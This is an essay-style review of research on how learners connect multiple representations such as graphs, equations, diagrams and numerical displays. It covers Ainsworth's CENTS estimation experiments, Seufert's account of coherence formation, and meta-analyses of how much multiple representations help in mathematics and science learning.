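A student who no longer needs the animation can still learn by comparing the graphs. This is the constructing function. Ainsworth hopes that learners who relate displays this way will discover which properties belong to the subject and which belong only to a particular display. For example, the distance line on the car screen curves and the velocity line is straight, but both describe a car that speeds up at the same steady rate.

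### From two graphs to a derivative

At five seconds, the student reads 25 metres on one graph and 10 metres per second on the other. An obvious way to connect the two numbers is to check how far the car goes in the next second. It reaches 36 metres at six seconds, so it covers 11 metres in that second, compared with 9 in the second before. The graphs are still consistent. The car speeds up throughout, so its average speed is above 10 metres per second over the second after the five-second mark and below 10 over the second before.

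A shorter interval gives the car less time to speed up. The car travels *t*² metres in *t* seconds, so it has gone 25 metres after 5 seconds and 26.01 metres after 5.1 seconds. It covers 1.01 metres in that tenth of a second, an average of 10.1 metres per second.

| Time after the five-second mark (s) | Distance covered (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 10.1 |
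| 0.01 | 0.1001 | 10.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.010001 | 10.001 |

The averages approach 10, the height of the velocity graph at 5 seconds, and the student can use algebra to see why. In the *h* seconds after that time, the car covers (5 + *h*)² − 25 = 10*h* + *h*² metres, and dividing by *h* gives an average of 10 + *h*. The student can make *h* as small as they like, but not zero, because the average would then be 0 ÷ 0, which has no value. For an interval starting at any other time *t*, the same working gives 2*t* + *h*, which approaches 2*t*, the formula for the velocity line.

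The averages approach a value called the derivative of the distance. The distance graph gives positions and the velocity graph gives speeds, but neither shows that each speed is the limit of averages calculated from the positions. Ainsworth suggests that students who understand why the velocity graph gives the gradient of the distance line may eventually understand how any function is related to its derivative. She adds that this is often difficult, even at quite advanced levels.

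The student can also go from velocity back to distance. The car's velocity is 10 metres per second at five seconds and 10.2 at 5.1 seconds, so its average over that interval is 10.1. Multiplying by 0.1 seconds gives 1.01 metres again, which is the area of a thin strip under the velocity line.

A drawing can show a reason that the graphs leave out. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* gives the example of relating quadratic equations to pictures of squares, and the car's formula can be drawn this way. A square with sides of 5 has an area of 25. If each side grows by 0.1, the area grows by 1.01, made up of two strips of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and a corner of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. As the added length shrinks, the corner shrinks much faster than the strips and soon becomes negligible. The 2 in 2*t* comes from the two strips. A student who expands the bracket gets the same terms, but may not see why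 there should be a 2.

### Abstraction, extension and relation

Ainsworth and Van Labeke count three processes as deeper understanding. One is abstraction, in which learners create a mental entity that serves as the basis for new concepts and procedures at a higher level of organisation. The derivative is such an entity, since a student who has it can ask about the rate of change of any quantity. Dienes (1973) argued that meeting the same mathematical concept in varying forms gives learners the opportunity to build such abstractions.

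Extension, a more modest process, is when a learner applies knowledge of a familiar representation to an unfamiliar one without fundamentally reorganising that knowledge. A student who can find the car's speed in a table by subtracting one distance from the next might realise that the same subtraction gives the rise between two points on the distance graph. In the third process, relational understanding, the learner comes to associate two representations they already know. Teachers sometimes treat this as a goal in itself, such as when they teach pupils to draw the graph of a given equation.

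What the learner already knows often determines which process takes place, whatever the designer intended. Given the same table and graph, someone who knows only tables can extend that knowledge to the graph, while someone who knows both may never have considered how they are related. Ainsworth and Van Labeke call the differences between the processes subtle, and say that all three may occur at some stage of learning with the same set of displays.

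A student may also know two representations without comparing them. A test of the constructing function therefore has to include questions that a student who can only use each representation separately would get wrong. The questions below would do this for the car.

| Process | Question | Why separate knowledge is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Here is a new distance graph. Sketch the velocity graph that goes with it. | The student has no velocity graph to read, so must work out its heights from the slopes |
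| Extension | You can find speeds from a table. Find one from this graph, with no table to help you. | The student has not been taught a method for the graph, so must adapt the one for the table |
| Abstraction | A tank holds *t*² litres after *t* seconds. How fast is it filling at three seconds? | Neither display was about water, so the student must recognise a rate of change in a new subject |

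The answer to the last question is 6 litres per second. None of the questions proves that a student has compared the representations. For example, a student who has memorised the rule "the derivative of *t*² is 2*t*" can answer the one about the tank without comparing them, so a researcher also needs to know what the student was taught.

### Adding light rays to a simulation

*Making the invisible visible* (Olympiou, Zacharia and de Jong, 2013) tested whether students learn more about optics when a simulation shows abstract objects as well as concrete ones. Ainsworth describes the abstract displays as ray diagrams. Suppose a card 10 centimetres wide stands halfway between a small lamp and a wall. The concrete display would show a shadow 20 centimetres wide. With rays added, a student could see straight lines leaving the lamp, passing the edges of the card and spreading to twice the card's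 width at the wall.

Thirty-six students used a simulation with only concrete objects, and 33 used one with both concrete and abstract objects. Both groups worked through the same three sections of material, the third of which covered more complex mechanisms. The researchers tested conceptual understanding before and after each section and the whole course. The abstract objects helped only students with low prior knowledge in the first two sections, but also helped students with higher prior knowledge in the third.

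Ainsworth briefly summarizes the result, writing that the additional representation improved learning of difficult concepts but not of simple mechanisms. The full result is more useful to a designer because beginners benefited from the additional representation even when the material was simpler. Olympiou and colleagues conjecture that students with more knowledge could imagine the abstract concepts when the mechanism was simple, but needed to see them when it was complex.

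Ainsworth presents the study as evidence for the constructing function, and the students may have worked out the mechanism by relating the rays to the objects. But the rays also gave them information the other group lacked. A student could learn why the shadow is wide from the rays without closely relating the two displays, which would be a complementary benefit. The study had no group that saw only the rays. If such a group had done as well as the group with both displays, comparing the displays would have added nothing.

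### Several representations in algebra lessons

Teachers have also tried multiple representations in ordinary lessons. *Learning by understanding* (Brenner, Mayer and colleagues, 1997) studied their role in learning algebra. *Reforming Mathematics Classroom Pedagogy* (2011), a research review from CCRC at Columbia University, counts this among four high-quality studies in elementary and middle schools that support teachers and students routinely using multiple representations when solving problems. Together with a fifth study, they indicate that improving students' skill at representing problems has a small to moderate positive effect on learning mathematics.

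In Çıkla-Akkuş's thesis, *Çoklu Temsil Temelli Öğretimin Yedinci Sınıf Öğrencilerinin Cebir Performansına, Matematiğe Karşı Tutumuna*, seventh-graders taught with multiple representations outperformed conventionally taught pupils in algebra. In interviews, they were able to use the most appropriate representation for a given problem. The algebra result is good evidence for teaching with several representations, but it shows little about which function they served. A pupil who can put a problem into a table, a graph or an equation may do better simply by picking the most convenient one, which is all that the complementary function requires.

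Amit and Fried (2005), in *Multiple Representations in 8th Grade Algebra Lessons*, are more doubtful. They observed lessons on linear equations and questioned how far pupils realise the potential of standard representations in a real classroom. Their qualitative data can't be compared with the review's average effect, but a class could easily improve its test scores while many pupils still treated the graph and the equation as separate topics.

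### One student's graphs and equations

In a chapter of about 120 pages, Schoenfeld, Smith and Arcavi (1993) traced in fine detail how one student's understanding changed, a method called microgenetic analysis. Ainsworth cites it as a case in which a learner struggled to see how representations were related, even in the kind of computer environment built to help.

Students have a lot to connect even when the car's graph is a straight line. If the car is already moving at 4 metres per second when the clock starts, its velocity is *v* = 4 + 2*t*. The 4 is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and the 2 is its slope. The line also crosses the horizontal axis at *t* = −2, but a student who expects every visible feature of the graph to have its own number in the equation won't find −2 there. Changing only the 2 to a 4 makes the line steeper and also moves the horizontal crossing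 to *t* = −1.

Such a student might plot the line correctly, point by point, and read any value from it, and still not know which number in the equation to change to move the whole line up. Dynamic linking would show the line moving after each change, but the student would still have to work out why it moved that way.

A classroom study suggests that this difficulty isn't rare, which the case of one student couldn't show. Yerushalmy (1991), in *Student perceptions of aspects of algebraic function using multiple representation software*, found that the software and the teaching method improved students' understanding of three aspects of functions and prompted original conjectures, but the students did not spontaneously connect their algebraic manipulations with the visual display. If Yerushalmy had tested only their understanding of functions, comparing representations would have seemed successful.

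### Is the evidence elusive?

Ainsworth says that evidence for the constructing function tends to be hard to find, and that novices often don't benefit in the ways designers intend. But she also concludes in the same chapter that learners who must systematically relate representations can gain deeper understanding, given time and support. The two judgements are compatible if novices rarely make the connections unprompted. She also points to abundant evidence that experts, such as professional chemists, use several representations fluently. This doesn't show that comparing representations made them experts, since people who know a subject well will find its displays easier to connect.

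The first evaluation of DEMIST, the population program from the first section, is one of the few studies to score the relevant abilities separately. Ainsworth and Van Labeke gave 18 undergraduates multiple-choice questions on concepts, on single representations and on relations between representations. In a question on relations, students had to find which of four different displays did not show the same data as the others. Guessing would give a score of 25 per cent.

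| Type of question | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 41.2 | 61.3 |
| Single representation | 52.9 | 59.9 |
| Relations between representations | 11.8 | 33.8 |

The score for relations rose by 22 percentage points, slightly more than the score for concepts, but it started below chance and was not significantly above chance at the end. The later test also had more questions, some of them harder, so it is uncertain how much each score really rose. The students clearly learned something about populations, but there is little sign that they could relate the displays by the end.

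They may have had trouble reading the individual displays, though. They got about 40 per cent of the single-representation questions wrong, and someone who misreads one of four displays may well choose the wrong odd one out. Researchers need separate scores for each display to tell whether a student failed to read a representation or failed to relate it to another. Nathan, Alibali and colleagues (2010) found that such scores also vary with the problem. Before a nine-week algebra course, 82 middle school students did better with verbal representations on linear problems and better with equations on harder, nonlinear ones. A student who fails to match a verbal description with an equation may therefore be relating them poorly on one problem and misreading the equation on the next.

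Ainsworth's account of research by Van der Meij and de Jong (2006, 2011) shows that whether a simulation appears to work depends on what is measured. Their simulation taught moments, the turning effects of forces, with equations and graphs linked to a concrete animation. Learners gained knowledge of the subject and got better at seeing similarities between representations. There was little evidence that they could transfer what they had learned or that they understood how to transform one representation into another. Ainsworth concludes that the simulation succeeded at constraining interpretation but not at constructing deeper understanding, though she notes that the lessons were short.

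Short lessons may explain much of the missing evidence. Ainsworth complains that too many studies give learners enough time to learn about the representations but not to learn with them. In longer studies by White and Pea (2011) and Furberg, Kluge and Ludvigsen (2013), students worked together, gradually coordinating their representations and refining their understanding. School tests may also miss some gains because they rely mainly on writing and mathematics and seldom require pupils to relate different forms of representation.

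A convincing experiment would give every student the same two graphs of the car and the same amount of time to study them. Half would answer questions that need only one graph at a time, and the other half would match slopes on the distance graph with heights on the velocity graph. Researchers would then test translation by asking everyone for a velocity graph to match an unfamiliar distance graph, and transfer by asking how fast the tank is filling. Asking how far the car had gone at five seconds would reveal little, because anyone who remembers the distance graph can answer. If the group that matched the graphs did better on both tests but no better at reading the graphs separately, the comparison would be the most likely reason.

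## How learners connect representations and why they often fail

Learners who try to match slopes on a distance graph with heights on a velocity graph can make mistakes at several steps, from reading an axis to checking the result.

### The steps of translation

In the run where the car speeds up for five seconds and then holds a steady 10 metres per second, the distance graph curves upwards to 25 metres and continues as a straight line. The velocity graph climbs to 10 and then levels off. A student must do roughly five things to connect the later parts of the two graphs.

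| Step | What the student does with the two graphs |
|---|---|
| Learn each display's conventions | Finds out that height means metres on one graph and metres per second on the other |
| Pick out the relevant parts | Notices the straight stretch of the distance line and the level stretch of the velocity line |
| Match part to part | Pairs the two stretches, since both begin at five seconds |
| Match relation to relation | Sees that the distance line rises 10 metres every second and the velocity line stands at 10, so slope on one graph corresponds to height on the other |
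| Notice and repair mismatches | Checks the pairing against the rest of the run and changes it if something conflicts |

Students don't have to follow these steps in order, and may return to the axis labels when they notice a mismatch. Suppose a student assumes that a steep line on one graph corresponds to a steep line on the other. The distance line is steepest after five seconds, so the student pairs that stretch with the climbing part of the velocity line. But the velocity line climbs only before five seconds. Comparing the times makes the conflict obvious, but a student who doesn't compare them will carry the wrong rule into the next problem.

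A student can also find the right pairs for a shallow reason. They can match the straight stretch of the distance graph to the level stretch of the velocity graph by using only the time axes, without understanding why the two correspond. That student would not know how to sketch the velocity graph for a new distance graph.

### Matching elements and matching structures

Seufert, in *Supporting Coherence Formation in Learning from Multiple Representations*, draws the same distinction in general terms. Learners have to connect corresponding elements (the parts) and corresponding structures (the relations among the parts). They have to work out the relations within each display before they can compare them across displays. Seufert borrows the idea from structure mapping, an account of how people understand analogies.

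Her own teaching material shows why one kind of match can occur without the other. University students learned about iron and vitamin C in the body from six displays, two at a time. One pair combined a text about transferrin, a protein that carries iron, with a diagram of a reaction between zinc and copper. According to the text, transferrin takes up iron only as Fe³⁺ and releases it only after the iron gains an electron from vitamin C and becomes Fe²⁺. In the diagram, zinc gives two electrons to Cu²⁺.

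| Role in the reaction | In the text | In the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Gains electrons | Fe³⁺ | Cu²⁺ |
| What it becomes | Fe²⁺ | Cu |
| Gives electrons away | Vitamin C | Zn |

The text describes iron and vitamin C, while the diagram shows zinc and copper, so a student can't match them by name. Matching them by appearance would mislead the student, because Fe²⁺ and Cu²⁺ are both labeled "2+", but Fe²⁺ has already gained its electron and Cu²⁺ is about to gain two. Only a student who understands the relation "gives electrons to" in both displays can see the correct pairs.

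Seufert attributes the difficulty partly to the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few chunks of information at a time. A chemist can store the whole transferrin reaction as one chunk, an exchange of electrons, but a beginner has to hold the iron, its charge, the electron and the vitamin separately while turning to the diagram, which adds just as many items. She adds that novices often focus on surface features and can't tell which entities matter, so they may fill their memory with the wrong items.

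The more matches a reader must make between two displays, the more likely it is that at least one will be wrong. As a hypothetical example, suppose each display shows five parts joined by five links, so that connecting them fully takes ten matches. If the reader has a 90 per cent chance of getting each match right, independently of the rest, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting all ten right, the reader would need to get each match right about 99 per cent of the time.

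Matches are unlikely to be independent. A student who pairs Fe²⁺ with Cu²⁺ will probably get the links wrong too, so mistakes tend to occur together. If each reader made either all ten matches or none, a 90% success rate on each match would mean that 90% of readers made all ten, compared with about 35% if the matches were independent. The actual rate is probably somewhere between the two for most readers. Dependence can also help, because a student who has grasped one relation can use it to correct mismatched parts.

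### Two displays of the same error

In a 2002 paper in the *Journal of the Learning Sciences*, Ainsworth, Bibby and Wood reported the best-known test of how the choice of displays affects translation. They used CENTS, the program that teaches children to estimate. *Designing and evaluating multi-representational learning environments for primary mathematics* describes the experiments in detail.

In CENTS, a child estimates a product such as 14 × 16 in two ways. Rounding gives 10 × 20 = 200. Truncating, which keeps the first digit of each number and replaces the rest with zeros, gives 10 × 10 = 100. The exact answer is 224, so the rounded estimate is 11 per cent too low and the truncated one 55 per cent too low. Before the program shows the error, the child marks a prediction of it on two of the four displays used across the experiments.

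| Display | Type | How it shows an estimate 11 per cent too low |
|---|---|---|
| Splatwall | Picture | A paintball hits the wall a little below the middle |
| Archery target | Picture | An arrow lands in the second ring from the centre |
| Numerical display | Mathematical | −11% |
| Histogram | Mathematical | Shading in the band for 10–20% |

The splatwall and the numerical display show the direction and size of the error, while the target and the histogram show only its size, in bands of 10 per cent. One group of twelve children used the two pictures (the splatwall and the target), another used the two mathematical displays (the histogram and the numerical display), and a mixed group used the target with the numerical display. Twelve more children took the tests without using the program.

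An analysis of each display by itself suggested that the mixed pair would be best, because it joined an easy picture to an exact number, but an analysis of translation between the displays suggested the opposite. To turn "−11%" into a ring, a child has to ignore the minus sign, know that each ring stands for 10 per cent and count outwards from the centre. A child with the histogram can look for the band that contains 11.

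In the first experiment, 48 pupils aged nine and ten of mixed ability took part. Three groups used the program for 80 to 100 minutes over two sessions, and all three became better at estimating. After Ainsworth corrected for misplaced zeros, their average error fell from 39 to 26 per cent, while the group without the program did not improve. A second paper test asked children to tick one of nine boxes to show how far off they thought an estimate was. The pictures group's average error on this test fell from 3.46 boxes to 2.44, and the mathematics group's fell from 3.06 to 2.28. The mixed group's went from 3.06 to 2.67, which was not a significant improvement.

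This is weak evidence on its own, because the mixed group finished less than half a box behind the others. The computer records are more informative because they include every child's predictions on both displays, so Ainsworth could compare the two predictions even when both were wrong. A child who sees how the displays correspond should make the same error on both. The table shows the average gap between the two predictions, measured in bands of 10 per cent, with rounding and truncating combined. A gap of 0 means full agreement, and the largest possible gap is 4.

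| Group | First experiment, session 1 | First experiment, session 2 | Second experiment, session 1 | Second experiment, session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Mixed | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

Ainsworth ran the second experiment to find out whether the mixed group had simply needed more time. Teachers picked 48 pupils who were among the best at mathematics in their classes, and those with the program used it for 150 to 220 minutes over four sessions. The mixed group's two marks were still a whole band apart at the end.

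But the mixed group now did well on the paper test. Its average fell from 4.60 boxes to 1.99, about the same as the mathematics group's 2.07 and the pictures group's 2.27. The computer records may explain this improvement. Over the four sessions, the mixed group's predictions on the numerical display went from being off by about 19 percentage points to about 11, but its predictions on the target did not improve. Ainsworth infers that these children made what she calls "a highly sensible decision" to give up on the target and concentrate on the numbers, which showed everything the target did and the direction as well.

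Both displays were usable. The pictures group used the same target more successfully, and the mathematics group learned to use the same numerical display. But how well children used a display depended on which other display was on the screen. That shouldn't happen if they interpreted each display only by thinking about the sums, so the trouble seems to lie in connecting the two displays.

The program also gave the mixed group plenty of chances to learn the connection. After each prediction, it showed the true error on both displays, so a child might see "−11%" beside an arrow in the second ring. With eight questions a session and two estimates for each, a child in the second experiment saw about sixty correct pairings. The children therefore failed both to match the parts at first and to correct their mismatches later. Perhaps they compared each prediction with the true error on the same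 display and never compared the two displays.

The second experiment changed both the length of the teaching and the ability of the pupils, so it can't show which change improved the mixed group's test scores. Both experiments also used the same mixed pair. Ainsworth's thesis acknowledges that testing a histogram with a splatwall would have shown whether other mixtures cause the same trouble.

A later experiment in the thesis partly answers this. It used a different mixed pair, the splatwall and the numerical display. Although these two displays carry exactly the same information, the correlation between children's marks on them was only about 0.4 after two sessions, compared with 0.77 for children who had two pictures with the same information. The two groups still improved equally on the paper test. Since either display was sufficient by itself, children could learn from one without connecting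 it to the other.

Correlation can also overstate how well a child's marks on two displays agree. A child might mark 1, 2 and 3 per cent on the numerical display when she marks the first, second and third rings on the target. Her marks would correlate perfectly, even though all three percentages belong in the first ring. In Seufert's terms, she would have matched the order but not the elements. For this reason, Ainsworth also measured the gap between marks in bands, which would average one band for this child.

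A small gap doesn't prove deep understanding. Ainsworth thinks the mathematics group connected its displays by using the numbers that appear on both, and she cites Dufour-Janvier and colleagues (1987), who found that children accepted two representations as equivalent only if they contained the same numbers. Matching numbers is a good way to start, but it would fail on the iron and copper reactions, where the shared "2+" leads to the wrong pair.

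### Misreading one of the displays

Some learners appear unable to translate between representations because they can't read one of them. The first CENTS experiment has signs of this. In the first session, pupils with lower mental arithmetic scores misjudged their errors by about 30 percentage points on the mathematics group's numerical display, but by only about 16 on the splatwall. Pupils with higher scores were about 12 points out on either display. This evidence is only suggestive, because each subgroup had only about six children and the difference in pattern fell just short of significance.

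By the second session, the weaker pupils in the mathematics group were off by about 16 points. Those in the mixed group had the same numerical display, but their error had fallen only from 25 points to 21. Reading a display is therefore hard to separate in practice from connecting it with another. Relating the number to a histogram gives a child some help in understanding what the number means, which children miss if they can't relate it to the target.

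Fractions give another example. *An investigation of fourth grade students performance and errors* covers 249 pupils aged nine and ten in Ankara, who had to turn fractions written in symbols into pictures. They made more errors with improper fractions, such as 5/4, and mixed numbers, such as 1¼, than with proper fractions, such as ¾.

A plausible reason is that a picture doesn't always show what counts as the whole. For 3/4, a pupil can cut a circle into quarters and shade three. For 5/4, the pupil needs two circles cut into quarters, with five pieces shaded. That picture shows 5/4 of one circle, but it also shows 5/8 of the pair. A pupil who has learned only that the bottom number gives the total number of pieces will draw 5/4 wrongly or not at all. The rule works for every proper fraction the pupil has drawn from a single circle, so the pupil may have had no earlier chance to notice the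 mistake.

The direction of conversion also affects how well learners connect representations. Torma and Kosztolányi (2025), in *Conversion between different symbolic representations of rational numbers among 9th-grade students*, tested nearly 800 pupils aged 14 and 15. Fewer than 40 per cent correctly solved word problems about fractions and percentages. Pupils did better, and converted more successfully, when the problem gave a fraction and asked for a percentage.

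Translating in one direction can take different steps from translating back. To turn ⅜ into a percentage, a pupil divides 3 by 8 and multiplies by 100, which gives 37.5. To go back, the pupil has to write 37.5 per cent as 375/1000 and then notice that 125 divides both numbers. So test results for one direction may be a poor guide to how well pupils translate in the other. Word problems also require pupils to understand the story and choose a calculation, so some of the pupils who failed may have been able to convert the numbers.

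### Staying with one display

Other learners never match representations because they attend to only one. Ainsworth warns that learners offered several representations may not choose to attend to them all, citing an eye-movement study by Schwonke, Berthold and Renkl (2009). Seufert reviews research in which learners with little prior knowledge concentrated on a single representation, often the more familiar or concrete one. She cites work by Tabachneck and Simon in which such learners switched only when they had trouble understanding the one they were using.

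A switch of this kind lets the learner avoid a difficulty without translating between the representations. For example, a student who can't follow a paragraph on why a tax raises the price of bread might turn to the supply and demand graph and read off the new price. The student then has an answer but still doesn't know which sentence in the paragraph describes which movement on the graph.

Algebra pupils can behave in a similar way even after lessons with linked displays. In the study by Yerushalmy from the previous section, only 12 per cent of answers used both numerical and visual forms. This figure doesn't show how many pupils were able to use both, because a pupil who can find an answer from the numbers doesn't need the graph.

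The second CENTS experiment is more informative because it tested the connection directly. The mixed group's marks did not converge, and the children then appeared to rely on the numerical display alone, which worked because it held all the information. If they had preferred the target display, as research on familiar and concrete displays might suggest, they would have learned how large their errors were but not whether their estimates were too high or too low.

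### Chemists and chemistry students

Experts move between representations much more freely than learners do. In *Material and Social Affordances of Multiple Representations for Science Understanding*, Kozma reviews his research group's experiments and observations with professional chemists and students. The chemists coordinated features within and across representations. Ainsworth describes how they transformed one representation into another, moving between text, their own diagrams and NMR spectra, and how this helped them build knowledge with colleagues.

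An NMR spectrum is a graph whose peaks depend on the surroundings of particular atoms in a molecule. A molecule of ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, has six hydrogen atoms, three on one carbon atom, two on the next and one on the oxygen. Its hydrogen spectrum has three groups of peaks, with areas in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. A chemist can translate between the two by matching each group of peaks with a place in the molecule and the ratio of the areas with the numbers of atoms. Someone who expects one peak for each atom will look for six peaks and fail to match the spectrum to the molecule.

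The students in Kozma's research focused on the surface features of single representations and had difficulty connecting one representation with another. They also did not construct representations to help them think or talk with each other. They went wrong at the step of picking out the relevant parts, which would make the later matching difficult even for a willing student. A student who thinks the height of a peak or the colour of a ball in a model is what matters may find nothing in the other display to match it with.

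Ainsworth says that researchers have made similar observations in physics, medicine and economics, citing Tabachneck, Leonardo and Simon (1994) for economics. Since the gap appears in these subjects as well as chemistry, it is unlikely to come from something peculiar to chemical diagrams.

The cause of the gap is less clear. Professional chemists know more chemistry than students, but they also have different reasons for using displays. A chemist who wants to convince a colleague that a reaction has worked must point to a peak and name the part of the molecule responsible. A student who only has to follow a procedure and hand in a result may have no reason to draw or compare anything. Some of students' apparent inability to connect representations may therefore come from the tasks they are given.

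### Are the displays just too new?

Many of the learners in these studies were new to the displays, so the researchers may have measured how hard it is to read something unfamiliar. People might connect displays without much trouble once they knew them well. Ainsworth lends this some support, complaining that short studies teach people about representations and leave little time to learn with them. *How to schedule multiple graphical representations?* offers a related hypothesis, that learners may need to become fluent with each representation before they can move flexibly between them.

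The second CENTS experiment was designed with this objection in mind. Learning a new task takes up working memory, and practice should free some of it for connecting the displays. The results for the mathematics group, which used two mathematical displays, fit this account. Its predictions were inaccurate and its marks poorly matched at first, but both improved. The mixed group, which used one of those displays and a picture, had the same practice, but its marks came no closer together. If newness were the only problem, the mathematics group should have struggled at least as much as the mixed group.

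Pupils of 14 and 15 are likely to be familiar with fractions and percentages. Torma and Kosztolányi's results therefore suggest that pupils can know two forms for years and still be unable to convert between them in a word problem.

The sceptic could still reply that the children in the mixed group failed to learn the target display, and so never reached the stage of connecting it with the numbers. Their predictions on the target stayed poor, and they did not have to show that they could read it on its own before using it with the numbers. Three hours over four sessions is long for an experiment, but Ainsworth herself says that competence with representations takes many years.

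The pictures group complicates this reply, since its members read the same target more accurately, perhaps because the splatwall helped them understand it. Both displays show an error as a distance from a goal, so a child who understood one had a good idea of how the other worked. In that case, the mixed group had trouble with the target because it failed to connect the displays, not the other way around.

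An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would teach every child to read the target and the numerical display separately, until each child made almost no errors on either. They would then put the two side by side and ask the child to mark the same error on both. If the marks agreed at once, the sceptic would be right about these displays. If children who could read "−11%" and the second ring still marked different errors, the difficulty would have to lie in matching the two displays.

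## What helps learners connect representations, and by how much

Children who can read two displays separately may still fail to match them, so designers need ways to make the matching easier. Researchers have tried many, from moving a caption to asking learners to draw. But most of their experiments measure what students know about the subject at the end, not whether they connected the displays, so learning gains are only indirect evidence that students connected them better.

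### Average effects

*Are All Domains the Same?* (Liu, Ji and Guo, 2026) pooled 106 comparisons from 15 studies between students who learned mathematics from several types of representation and students who learned from one. Those with several did better on average, with a Hedges' g of 0.286 (the difference between the group means in standard deviations, corrected for small samples). If scores follow a normal curve, the average student with several representations did better than about 61 per cent of the students with one, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.069 to 0.502, so the average benefit could be anything from negligible to moderate.

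Individual comparisons varied much more, from −0.93 to 1.77, and 29 of the 106 favoured the single representation. Chance differences between small groups explain some of this, but Liu and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the variance to real differences between comparisons. Their estimates imply that the true effects, those the comparisons would show with unlimited numbers of students, have a standard deviation of about 0.45, so roughly a quarter of them would be negative. A teacher who adds a second representation to a lesson can expect a gain on average, but a loss is quite possible.

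The effect also depended on what the researchers added.

| Added to the single representation | Hedges' g | 95% interval | Studies | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic | −0.035 | −0.366 to 0.296 | 6 | 23 |
| Table of numbers | 0.366 | −0.086 to 0.819 | 2 | 6 |
| Algebra | 0.301 | −0.054 to 0.655 | 3 | 19 |
| Words | 0.425 | 0.052 to 0.797 | 4 | 17 |
| Graphic and algebra | 0.681 | 0.138 to 1.224 | 2 | 3 |

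Pictures can help people learn mathematics. When researchers compared equations alone with equations plus a graphic, ten comparisons favoured the pair and eleven favoured the equations alone, but all eleven came from three studies of probability. In two of those studies, by Berthold and Renkl (2009) and by Kolloffel, students given both representations did better on tests of concepts but worse on tests of carrying out procedures than students given equations alone.

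Suppose a bag holds two red balls and three blue ones, and a student wants the chance of drawing two reds in a row. The equation 2/5 × 1/4 = 1/10 gives the answer. A tree diagram shows why the second fraction is 1/4: after one red ball is drawn, one of the four left is red. A student who only has to calculate doesn't need the tree and may lose time on it. If the tree helps on one kind of test and hinders on the other, its average effect can be near zero.

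Liu and colleagues calculated each effect from final test scores, without using scores from before the lesson. Unless random assignment made the groups similar, a class that began ahead would appear to have learned more. Eight of the 17 studies in their wider review also lack a full description of the representations, so readers can't tell how much help students received with matching them.

### Solving equations with a mobile

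Malone, Altmeyer and colleagues (2020) registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data for *Homogeneous and heterogeneous multiple representations in equation-solving problems*, which makes it harder to choose an analysis to suit the results. Their 42 participants, mostly university students, each solved ten problems about a hanging mobile with small, medium and large discs.

In a problem of this kind, a large disc might balance a medium and a small one, and a medium disc might balance two small ones. The participant has to find which disc to add to a large one to balance two medium ones. The answer is a small disc, because a large disc weighs as much as three small ones and two medium discs weigh as much as four. Participants saw each problem as a picture of the mobile, as equations, as sentences, or as some combination of these.

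Participants solved more problems when they had several representations, but the effect was small. The number of representations explained about 2 per cent of the variance that other factors did not, and the result was significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers used because they had predicted the direction of the effect. No combination led to more correct answers than any particular single representation. Participants were also faster with the picture alone than with the text and equations together.

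They rated the picture the most helpful form (4.26 out of 5) and the text the least (1.57), the reverse of what the averages for adding graphics and words might suggest. An earlier experiment on logic problems by Ott and colleagues (2018), which Malone and her colleagues set out to replicate, fits those averages better. In that experiment, a combination helped only if it included text. But its pictures held too little information to solve the problems, whereas the picture of the mobile held all the information needed. The information in a display may therefore matter more than whether it is presented in words or pictures.

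The researchers also recorded eye movements and found that participants switched their gaze more often between a picture and symbols than between text and equations, but the number of switches did not explain how many problems they solved. Since every display contained the whole problem, participants could use one and ignore the rest. The displays also stayed visible throughout, so the experiment shows how people solve problems with several representations, not what they learn from them.

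### Kinds of support

In *The More the Better?*, a meta-analysis of 132 effect sizes from science, technology, engineering and mathematics, Rexigel, Kuhn and colleagues (2024) found that students with more than two representations performed slightly better than students with two (g = 0.118, 95 per cent interval 0.050 to 0.185). The average student with more than two would be ahead of about 55 per cent of those with two. They also found that the benefit depended mainly on whether students had appropriate support.

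That finding comes from comparing studies that differed in many ways besides support. Meta-analysts can test many moderators, which are factors that might explain why results differ. *From RAMSing to Rigor* (Bicakci, Heller and colleagues, 2026) examined 89 meta-analyses in the same fields and found that they often left out moderators that made no significant difference. Readers who see only the significant moderators will overrate them. Experiments that keep the displays the same and change only the support are better evidence.

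The review chapter *Interventions to support learning from multiple external representations* (2020) sorts supports by whether they come from the materials, the learner or a prompt that asks for a response, and reports positive effects for all three. Sorting them by the translation step they make easier is also useful, because a support can't help much with a step learners don't struggle with.

| Support | What it makes easier | What it leaves to the learner |
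|---|---|---|
| Text beside the part it describes | Finding the part that a sentence refers to | Understanding the relation between parts |
| Matching colours and labels | Picking out parts and pairing them | Matching relations, such as slope with height |
| Dynamic linking | Pairing values that change together | Working out the rule behind the change |
| Assembling the correspondences | Noticing and repairing mismatches | Making every match |
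| Prompts to explain | Attending to relations as well as parts | Finding the explanation |
| Direct hints about matches | Matching relations | Reading each display well enough to use the hint |
| Practice in making connections | Making familiar matches quickly | Recognising when a new case needs a different match |
| Drawing | Finding gaps in one's own understanding | Choosing what to show, and how |

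### Closer text and matching colours

A textbook might print a diagram of the heart at the top of a page and describe its valves at the bottom. A student who reads that the valve between the left atrium and the left ventricle closes has to remember the sentence while looking for the valve. If the sentence is printed next to the valve, the student doesn't have to search for it.

*Multimedia Design for Learning* (Noetel, Griffith and colleagues, 2021) brings together 29 reviews of how to design multimedia learning material. It cites a meta-analysis by Schroeder and Cenkci (2018), with 58 comparisons and about 2,400 participants, which found that placing text near the relevant part of a picture improved learning (g = 0.63). That puts the average learner with the closer layout ahead of about 74 per cent of learners with the separated one. Both groups had the text and the picture, so the benefit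 comes from the layout alone. It is more than twice the average benefit that Liu and colleagues found for having several representations, though the two meta-analyses cover different subjects and tests.

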